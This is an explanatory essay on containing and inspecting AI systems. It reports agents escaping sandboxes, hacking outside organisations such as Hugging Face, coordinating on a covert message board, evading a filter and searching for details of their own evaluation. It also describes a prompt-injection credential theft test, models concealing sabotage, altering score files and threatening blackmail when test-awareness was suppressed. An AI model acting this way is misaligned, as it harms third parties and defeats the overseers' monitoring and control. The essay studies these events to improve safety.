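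Karnofsky's model for a tool AI was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best route in the same way and then drive it. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can replace an instruction to carry out the best plan with an instruction to explain it. He distinguished such a tool from an oracle in a box, which has its own aims that its keepers must restrain. A tool would have no aims, so it would have no motive to mislead anyone about its reasoning. Yoshua Bengio's more recent Scientist AI proposal has some of the same appeal.

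Yudkowsky replied that this only sounds simple when stated in English. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, people may be unable to check why it should work. Its designers would have to tell it to pick an explanation that people could understand. But a program that searches for the explanation with the best effect on the user's beliefs is already optimising something about a person, and specifying that effect safely takes great care. He also pointed out that most software doesn't offer suggestions. A car's stability control, for example, acts without the driver's approval.

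This reply shows that removing the final step leaves much of the problem in place. It doesn't show that tools are as dangerous as agents, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that it did. Karnofsky's readers found other ways for a tool to have effects. One commenter on his post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, shared Vinge's worry about people who follow advice they don't understand. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool looking for the best plan should consider every resource its owner has. The tool itself is one of the most powerful of these, so its honest advice might be to let it act.

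People may give a question-answering system the power to act without being advised to. Another commenter, a system administrator, described writing programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. Users of Claude Code did much the same when they began letting it proceed without asking them first.

The writer Gwern Branwen turned this tendency into a general argument, based partly on speed, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only about nine times faster, because the person now takes up more than 90% of the time. Each improvement in the AI thus makes it more tempting to remove the person. Branwen adds that the person may eventually contribute little but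 mistakes. He writes that when a human and a computer played chess as a team, human errors increasingly decided the result by around 2007.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard case. An agent can always decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. This argument is weaker than his first, because language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action in the world, and developers can add agency afterwards with comparatively little effort.

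The argument about speed remains, and the market has largely gone the way Branwen predicted. Developers first offered language models as chatbots, which are close to Karnofsky's tools, and then turned the same models into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the obvious explanation that customers want agents and companies can make money from them. Karnofsky had anticipated the objection that people would build agents in a race for power. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore safety theory, so security measures would be needed to stop them. He seems not to have expected respectable companies to sell agents as ordinary products.

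The spread of agents doesn't show that confined question-answering is unsafe or useless. Karnofsky was right that the same model can often run either as an agent or as a question-answerer, so a company that sells agents could still restrict its most dangerous model to answering questions. How much this restriction slows the work depends on the task. If a new drug needs five years of trials, a day spent studying the oracle's reasons for proposing it adds about 0.05% to the total time. A coding agent, however, can write, run and correct a program before a person has finished reading the first version, but only if it has a computer to work on.

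## What happened when AI companies relied on sandboxes?

Developers usually give a coding agent a computer inside a sandbox. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems outside their sandboxes, including other organisations' systems. None of these agents was a superintelligence. Some were working on hacking tasks assigned by their developers, so their hacking is less surprising, but others were only trying to look something up.

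### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest escape began with a service for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. For many training and testing tasks, OpenAI gave its agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that downloaded packages from the internet.

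In May and June, agents in training turned this service into a message board. On 12 May one of them left a note asking others for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had reached the wider internet through the service, and agents later used the board to tell one another how to do it. On 4 July their traffic crashed the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and the company resumed its hacking evaluations. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board and regained access to the internet.

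The evaluation behind the attack was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to learn what its models could do, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have. An unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for most of what followed. The AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

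The agents first took control of part of an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained access to its internal messaging platform. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that the agents searched the company's messages for information about their own evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions four other services that the agents hacked, without naming them. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also moved further into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster.

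Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the board or realise how much the agents were communicating. Green harshly criticises OpenAI for not acting on the May sighting and for rebuilding the crashed service without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

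OpenAI already had programs that monitored its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a new incident because OpenAI already knew what this kind of behaviour looked like.

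The agents were trying to pass a test, not to win their freedom, and many of them were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the right answer through cheating, but some had read about the public version of the test and come to believe that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's own grader didn't check this, so the days the agents spent attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. The same pattern appeared in the impossible programming tasks, where the consequences were much smaller.

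Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Another stopped because it doubted that attacking a real company was within its task, but carried on after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took the post as authorisation, although the peer had no authority to give it. Nobody at OpenAI was persuaded to let the agents out, so this was the closest the incident came to a persuaded gatekeeper.

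In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was redesigning its networks so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. The company also extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools. This monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

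### Breaches elsewhere

Green writes that Anthropic has discovered incidents similar to OpenAI's, and mentions a milder one involving Google's Gemini. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites, and that the White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems. In May, Anthropic had already described Claude models escaping a sandbox to finish a task, and recognising a test in order to decrypt its answers.

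Most agent runs probably don't include an unsanctioned action, but even a low rate matters to a company that runs thousands of agents. If 1% of runs included one, the company would expect about 50 such runs in every 5,000.

Agents have also crossed boundaries on tasks unrelated to hacking. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026) reports that the security researcher Rowan Howard-Jones found that agents linked to OpenAI had probed the statistics system of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, more than 16,000 times between 13 April and 19 June. The agents were apparently looking for economic data that was already public. When ordinary requests failed, they disguised their requests to get past a filter that, according to his research, did not exist. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security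 overhaul* reports that OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The escape of 20 September

By September OpenAI had taken its most advanced models off the live internet during training and given them a stored copy of part of the web instead. An agent still got out on 20 September. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* explains that the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from some clues. Its search tool found nothing useful, so it tried to reach ordinary search engines directly, but the barrier stopped it. It then found a network service inside the sandbox that OpenAI had misconfigured, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

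According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, the agent first asked what the capital of France is. After getting the correct answer, it sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task. It never found the author and reported this accurately at the end.

The chatbot's reply reached the agent at 9:50. OpenAI's monitoring raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a staff member acknowledged it at 10:05. The run continued until 12:34. An automatic stop should have ended it but failed, and Origo adds that it was unclear whether staff should intervene manually. Under the rule OpenAI had published a month earlier, staff should have paused the run by about 10:35 unless they had established that the alert was false.

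The company noticed this escape within minutes, compared with weeks in the summer, but then lost most of that advantage by responding slowly. The argument that an imperfect barrier gives defenders time holds only if they use it. The delay did little harm here because the agent spent it asking a chatbot about a blogger. An agent that had reached Hugging Face's servers could have done a lot of damage in two and a half hours.

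OpenAI closed the route with two independent blocks and decided not to restart that training run. It also paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. It reviewed older records and found similar attempts, some of which its monitoring had not properly caught. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises. They recommend alerts that automatically pause a run and unalterable records of agents' actions.

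### Misconfigured boxes and defeated ones

In the September case, OpenAI had set up the box wrongly. Part of the barrier was missing, so the failure gives little evidence about whether a capable system could defeat a properly built one, and more about how reliably people build them. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, a leading AI company made a basic mistake in an environment where it had reason to expect trouble. Any realistic estimate of how well containment works has to include such mistakes.

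The September escape resulted from the agent's persistence as well as a configuration error. A faulty setting can sit in a network for years without doing any harm if no program looks for it. This agent looked for one because it couldn't finish its task otherwise, though it hadn't been instructed to test its limits. As agents become more persistent, they can escape through small errors that engineers could once tolerate.

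The Hugging Face case comes closer to the older claim that boxes fail against capable systems. OpenAI had tested and validated that sandbox, but the agents got through it by combining previously unknown flaws. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that every major sandboxing product they checked had a recent record of critical vulnerabilities. They were worried about AI smarter than humans, but the agents that got through OpenAI's sandbox were much weaker than that.

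The number of agents probably mattered as much as their ability. If each agent had only a 1-in-500 chance of finding a usable flaw, and the chances were independent, 1,000 agents would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one. With a message board, one agent could then share its discovery with all the others. A designer who considers only whether a single agent could escape will therefore underestimate the risk.

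This sandbox, however, was not strong by the standards of the containment literature. All the agents could use one shared service that was connected to the internet, so whoever controlled it could get out and coordinate with the others. There was no second barrier of a different kind behind it, with a detector in between, and the reasoning monitors were off. The agents were also very different from Vinge's patient prisoner, because they weren't discreet and their traffic crashed the service they depended on. Once OpenAI's security team understood what was happening, it stopped them quickly.

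OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is encouraging about the models, but it doesn't show how strong the sandbox is, since a sandbox is meant for cases where the model's good behaviour fails.

The cases of 2026 support a more limited claim than Vinge's, that agents well short of superintelligence can defeat the kind of sandbox a leading company was using for its riskiest tests. It remains unknown whether a much stronger sandbox would hold a much more capable system. The evidence is also probably skewed towards clumsy escapes, because those are the ones people notice. Green, who says he is mostly judging other people's arguments, thinks there may be many more events than the known ones. Outside investigators were still finding traces of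 agents on public websites when he wrote.

### Training in an offline world

The companies continued to use sandboxes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes a stricter one, in which the company now trains its most advanced models without any live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but use them in an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages. They can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluations.

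The agent in the September escape broke out of the offline world, though some press coverage presents that world as the response to the escape. OpenAI responded by adding a stronger boundary around it. According to EdexLive, the company now requires the boundary to hold even when agents make sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach it. An engineering team has thus adopted the premise of the old AI box as a specification.

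The arrangement partly resembles Chalmers's leakproof world, since agents act on a copy and can't reach the real thing. But Chalmers also wanted to keep information about humanity from getting in, and a stored copy of the web contains a great deal of it. No copy can hold everything, either, so an agent will sometimes need a page that isn't there. The September escape began after a search found nothing, and tasks that nobody had ever solved led to most of the activity in July. An offline world might therefore give agents more reasons to look for a way out, unless developers remove the tasks it can't support or train agents to stop and report the problem. OpenAI says it is working on both.

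After July OpenAI reduced the number of outside connections but kept some for measurement, record-keeping and checking identities, so the boundary isn't an air gap. It then had its own models attack what remained. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* lists three objectives: reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. The attackers included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, a forthcoming model for security work. They worked in teams on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure, with access to code and configuration details that a confined agent might not have. Some tests assumed that the inner defences had already failed and that an agent controlled the machine its sandbox ran on. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the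 exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

The results were mixed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". But they found previously unknown flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that confined them, and covert channels through shared hardware. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* also quotes the announcement as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the remaining connected services, which gave them limited forms of internet access.

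Both statements can be true, because the first allows for routes that are hard to exploit and for easy ones that would set off an alarm. OpenAI tested a barrier together with its monitors, and its claim is about the combination. After September, much depends on whether someone acts on the alarm.

The covert channels are less alarming than some headlines suggested. In most of those tests, OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or told them how to use it, and most of the channels were slow and hard for models to exploit. Still, they confirm that the problem Lampson described in 1973 exists today.

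When a company uses its own models to attack its sandbox, the test gets harder as the models become more capable, which no team of human testers could match for long. But the test depends on the models' effort, and a misaligned model might find a way out without reporting it. Even models that try their best can miss weaknesses, and according to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI acknowledges that future models may find some that these ones missed.

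Outside checks are still limited. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

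The search did benefit everyone else by uncovering a security flaw in Brotli, a very widely used data-compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They have since released one. OpenAI also contributed fixes to several other pieces of shared software.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. It intends to keep the models offline until better safeguards justify broader access, but has not said what those safeguards would be. By November, OpenAI was treating the sandbox as one of several layers and warning against relying on it alone, as described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet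 two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and TechCentral.ie specifies that Anthropic switched off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### The price of an air gap

If the remaining connections are the weak points, the obvious fix is to remove them too, and people often suggested this in 2026. An OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously complained in September that nearly everything he wrote drew five to ten comments telling him to secure the sandboxes or just unplug the models. He replied that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments the models train in. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* records his view that sandboxing is harder than it sounds but still tractable.

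Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in comments relayed by InfoCom that if a company physically separated its AI data centres from the internet, its researchers could no longer work on them remotely. The company would in effect have to move its research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. Adler doubted that the gain in security would justify this burden for a company that did it alone.

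He made these comments before OpenAI announced its offline environment, which avoids most of the drawbacks he describes by disconnecting the models but not the staff. This leaves some links to the outside, and OpenAI's test agents kept finding flaws in those links.

How much protection an air gap would add depends on the threat. In July it would probably have protected Hugging Face, because no service inside the data centre would have had an outside connection to exploit. It would not have stopped the agents from leaving one another messages or taking over OpenAI's research cluster, since both happened inside the company's own systems. OpenAI's cheaper approach has still involved two interruptions to its most advanced training in about two months and a permanent expense for monitoring.

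Adler's qualification about acting alone may be the most important part of his argument, because if every leading developer had to accept the same restrictions, none would fall behind the others by complying. All would still have to pay for the relocation. An air gap might also make sense for a few of the most dangerous experiments, where few researchers would have to move.

### Capping the damage in products

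A company can't cut the connection if customers want its product to work on their files and use the web. In its account of how it contains Claude, written two months before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic starts instead with the aim of limiting how much damage a failure could do, which engineers call its "blast radius".

Anthropic divides risk into the chance of a failure and the harm a failure could cause. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance of failure, but the possible harm grows whenever people give an agent more access. Suppose an agent goes badly wrong in one task in 10,000 and can destroy £1,000 worth of work. The expected loss is 10p per task. If its makers cut the failure rate to one in 100,000 but give it access to systems worth £1 million, the expected loss rises to £10, even though the agent fails a tenth as often. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude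 enough access to bring down one of the company's internal services, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. It held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged that the model could cause too much harm.

Its three main products use different boxes:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai (chat) | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from the current session, and nothing on the user's computer |
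| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | It can read the user's files and change those in the project folder, but has no network access by default |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has chosen, and approved network destinations |

The agent in the chat product can do the least damage, but it is also the least useful. Programmers need Claude Code to have more access. It can also rely more on its users, who can usually judge a technical command, although they paid less attention to each permission request as the number grew. Cowork is for office workers, so it has a stricter boundary, and it keeps passwords and similar credentials outside the virtual machine. A compromised agent could still ruin everything in the chosen folder, but it should not be able to access anything else until the user connects other services.

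In a test in February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers sent an employee an innocent-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine instructions, the prompt asked Claude to send the employee's login details to an outside address. The researchers repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude complied 24 times. Training and filters helped little, because the request came from the legitimate user, and a human contractor might well have done the same. A sandbox that kept the login details out of reach, or blocked the outgoing message, would have worked however convincing the email was.

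The sandboxes themselves had faults. Outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In Cowork, someone showed that a malicious file could instruct Claude to copy the user's other documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork can't operate without contacting Anthropic, so the company's address was on the sandbox's approved list. The sandbox correctly enforced this flawed rule and let the documents through.

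Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything a program can do there. OpenAI's package service had much the same defect. The company opened it for downloading software, and the agents found out what else it could do. Anthropic now checks whose account the traffic belongs to as well as where it is going. It also noticed that the widely used isolation software in its products had held up well, while the part that failed was a filter it had written itself. Many people have had the chance to attack and repair software that has long been in public use, but a company's own additions haven't had that testing. But OpenAI's test agents found new flaws in widely used software too, so a long record against human attackers may be weaker evidence that software is secure from now on.

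## Can people read what goes on inside a model?

Even a sound sandbox does not reveal the agent's aims. Interpretability researchers try to learn them from the network itself, by working out what its internal numbers represent. This would help most with a model that behaves well for bad reasons, because such a model can pass any test of its behaviour. As Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), checking a model for deceit by watching its behaviour is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. A deceptive model can easily produce a reassuring answer, but the computation behind that answer would probably be harder to disguise.

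### Audits and microscopes

Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) is Evan Hubinger's interpretation of how Olah thought this research could make AI safer.

The most important use was auditing models before release. Developers would inspect what a model had learned and, if they found something dangerous, discard the model and try again. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly altered an image classifier, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to find the alteration from the network's internals, without seeing any of the mistakes it caused. Hubinger adds that such audits should work as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

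Olah also hoped that engineers who understood their models would design them deliberately instead of by trial and error, and that they could train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. Olah and his co-authors had pointed out that a model trained this way may learn only to look right to the people inspecting it.

His most radical proposal was *microscope AI*. Developers would train a network to predict data, never let it act, and study its internals to learn what it had discovered about the world. People would then decide how to use that knowledge. Hubinger's example is Google Translate. An oracle version gives translations, while a microscope version would let linguists examine everything the network had implicitly learned about languages. Amodei mentions a more practical case. AI predicts DNA and protein sequences well, but from patterns that people struggle to understand,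 and early research suggests that interpretability can help explain them.

A microscope avoids some of an oracle's problems. The network doesn't produce answers for its operators, so it has no reward to gain by influencing them and no obvious way to send them a message. But people can still be harmed by acting on knowledge they have misread, and they need far better tools than an oracle's operators do because they must extract all the knowledge themselves. Olah mostly agreed with Branwen that agents would be more competitive. He thought microscopes were unlikely to keep up, though they might be viable for a while if the leading developers were far ahead.

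All of this depends on whether people can understand large networks at all. Olah thought that with enough work people could translate a network into code they could understand, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. He had noticed that better image classifiers tended to have clearer internal concepts, and he guessed that this trend would continue until models reached about human level. Beyond that, their concepts might remain clear but become alien to us. If he was right, interpretability would be most useful for systems short of superintelligence, and confinement also works best on those systems.

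Amodei describes the goal as an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he strongly expected researchers to have one within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the scan could come too late. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

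### Reading a list of numbers

A language model represents each word or word fragment it processes as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Each layer of the network changes the list. The list is a vector, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. The further an activation lies along the "France" direction, the more strongly the model is representing France.

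The simplest tool for finding such a direction is a *linear probe*. Suppose that a very small model has only two numbers in each activation, and its developers want to detect requests for help with a crime. They collect activations for requests they have already labelled, and an algorithm looks for weights that separate the two groups:

score = (*w*<sub>1</sub> × first number) + (*w*<sub>2</sub> × second number)

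In this invented example, weights of 1 and −1 do the job, with a score above zero meaning "criminal":

| Request | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| How can I copy someone's bank card? | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| How do I bake bread? | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| How do I renew my passport? | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If a new request about stealing a car produces 4 and 1, it scores 3 and the probe correctly flags it. But if a question about how a burglar alarm works produces 3 and 2, it scores 1 and the probe flags that too. The probe may have learned to detect the topic of burglary and theft instead of criminal intent, because the two always appeared together in the training examples. More varied examples would help, but the developers can't be sure they have thought of every such coincidence.

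A probe also finds only what its makers were looking for. To discover concepts nobody had labelled, researchers first examined individual *neurons*, the network's processing units. Amodei recounts that some had a clear meaning but most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In two dimensions, for example, only two directions can be at right angles, but a network can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. This causes little confusion as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

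A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the mixture. It is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions, called *features*, and rebuilds each activation by adding together a few of them. An activation might come out as 0.9 of a "bridge" feature plus 0.4 of a "San Francisco" feature, with some error left over. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total feature strength

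where λ sets how heavily the autoencoder pays for using features. Without the second term it could rebuild every activation from an uninformative jumble. The features come without names, so a person or another AI looks at the texts that activate each one and guesses what they have in common. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be 3% of them at most.

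Researchers then trace how features affect one another, and call a connected group of features a *circuit*. Amodei's example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". In 2025 researchers were finding circuits mostly by hand and had traced only a small number of the millions he expected to exist.

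None of these readings proves that the model uses what the researchers found, because the information might be present in an activation without affecting anything later. To test for an effect, researchers strengthen, remove or replace a pattern while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

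### Searching for a planted aim

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played a larger version of Olah's auditing game with a language model. They trained it to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit supposed errors in the automated system that scores models during training. One such error was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so the model sometimes added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams that didn't know the objective then had to work out what was wrong.

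The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk with the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to expose odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. Amodei says some teams used interpretability tools productively.

The experiment was a good demonstration that auditors can find a concealed aim they haven't been told about. It is weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the three teams with access to the model's internals also had its training data, which described the supposed errors at length. If a model developed a bad aim by accident, its training data would not contain such descriptions. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance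 that it was the team without access.

### Words a model hasn't written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to translate an activation directly into words. The method calculates how a small change to an activation in a middle layer changes the final layer, both at that point in the text and at all later points. If raising one number in the activation by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.03, the rate is 3. The table of all these rates is called a Jacobian.

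They average the tables over a thousand pieces of text, which separates what an activation generally leads the model to say from what it leads to in one particular passage. For a new activation *h*, the lens gives

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

where *J* is the averaged table for that layer, "norm" rescales the result, *W* is the model's own method of converting its final layer into a score for each word, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The top of the list shows which words the activation makes more likely, now or later. An older tool called the logit lens leaves out *J*, which makes its results unreadable in the earlier layers.

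Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the experiments more simply. In one, the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the question or the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so all four calculations used the same internal pattern.

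The patterns the lens can read make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. It holds only a few dozen concepts at once and accounts for under 10% of what goes on inside the model. When they removed its most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, they gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish.

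These results suggest that the lens could help catch a model that is plotting, since working out a plot takes several steps and should leave traces in the J-space. But a model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough might produce it as automatically as Claude produced Spanish, and the lens might show nothing. The lens did work in the one example of this kind that Anthropic describes. Its researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, the model's J-space contained "secretly" and "fraud" before it had written anything, while an unmodified model's J-space contained nothing similar.

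The most important result for safety testing came from a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some earlier Claude models had threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Switching patterns off may disturb other processing, so the result doesn't establish how the model would behave in a real office. But it makes the absence of blackmail in the original test much less reassuring.

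Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens captures the J-space only approximately and incompletely. It reads one word or word fragment at a time, so in its basic form it misses concepts that need several, and its output for roughly the first third of the network is mostly noise. A single word can also be ambiguous. In one case, a model that was supposed to improve a system's performance altered the file of scores instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as the model typed the false figures. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of the model's intentions, which is plausible given what the model was doing. But "data manipulation" is also an ordinary programming phrase, and without the altered file the word would have been weak evidence. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* makes the more general point that finding the circuit that performs a calculation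 does not by itself establish that the calculation amounts to an intention to deceive.

Anthropic has released code for the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic's own staff made the findings about blackmail and sabotage, using Anthropic's models.

### Interpretability and the decision to release

Anthropic now includes this kind of evidence in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes tests in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. It also compares the model's internals with another model's. Anthropic wrote that the testing as a whole had informed the release. It had found more misaligned behaviour in some areas, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but nothing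 serious enough to affect its decision to release the model.

Two models that followed in April came closer to testing whether a worrying internal reading can stop a release. According to *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), a third-party summary, early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules and covered it up, and features linked to concealment and strategic manipulation were active when they did. Anthropic restricted access to the model, but because of its hacking ability rather than these internal readings. Suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. The technology site All Things How reports that Anthropic hadn't fully resolved this finding when it released the model.

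Interpretability is now part of the evidence at one leading company and has revealed things that ordinary tests missed, but it did not decide the outcome in any of these three cases. That may be reasonable while nobody knows how much a given change in an internal reading should matter, but it also lets a developer under pressure to release a model treat a bad reading as a topic for further research.

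### What the critics doubt

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's calculations. He used to think this was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he explained why he had changed his mind.

His hardest question is how anyone could show that a model has no bad goals. Auditors who find a deceptive circuit have learned something important, but auditors who find none may have missed one. Existing tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and researchers can misinterpret the features they do find. He suspects that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. He thinks important abilities such as deception probably lie in the clean part, but he can't be sure. A capable model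 might also learn to arrange its calculations so that the tools can't read them.

One reader replied that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a deceptive circuit. Another reader pointed out that existing explanations cover about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they address. Nanda added that even the part people thought they understood could contain hidden information in the exact strengths of its features.

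Researchers also lack a reliable way to check their tools. To test a detector of strategic deception, they need examples in which they know a model was strategically deceiving someone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that no one has examples that are certain enough, and that existing evaluations don't avoid the problem. Researchers can instead use models with deliberately planted aims, but these aims may leave clearer traces than ones that developed gradually, so a detector could do well on planted aims and still miss natural ones.

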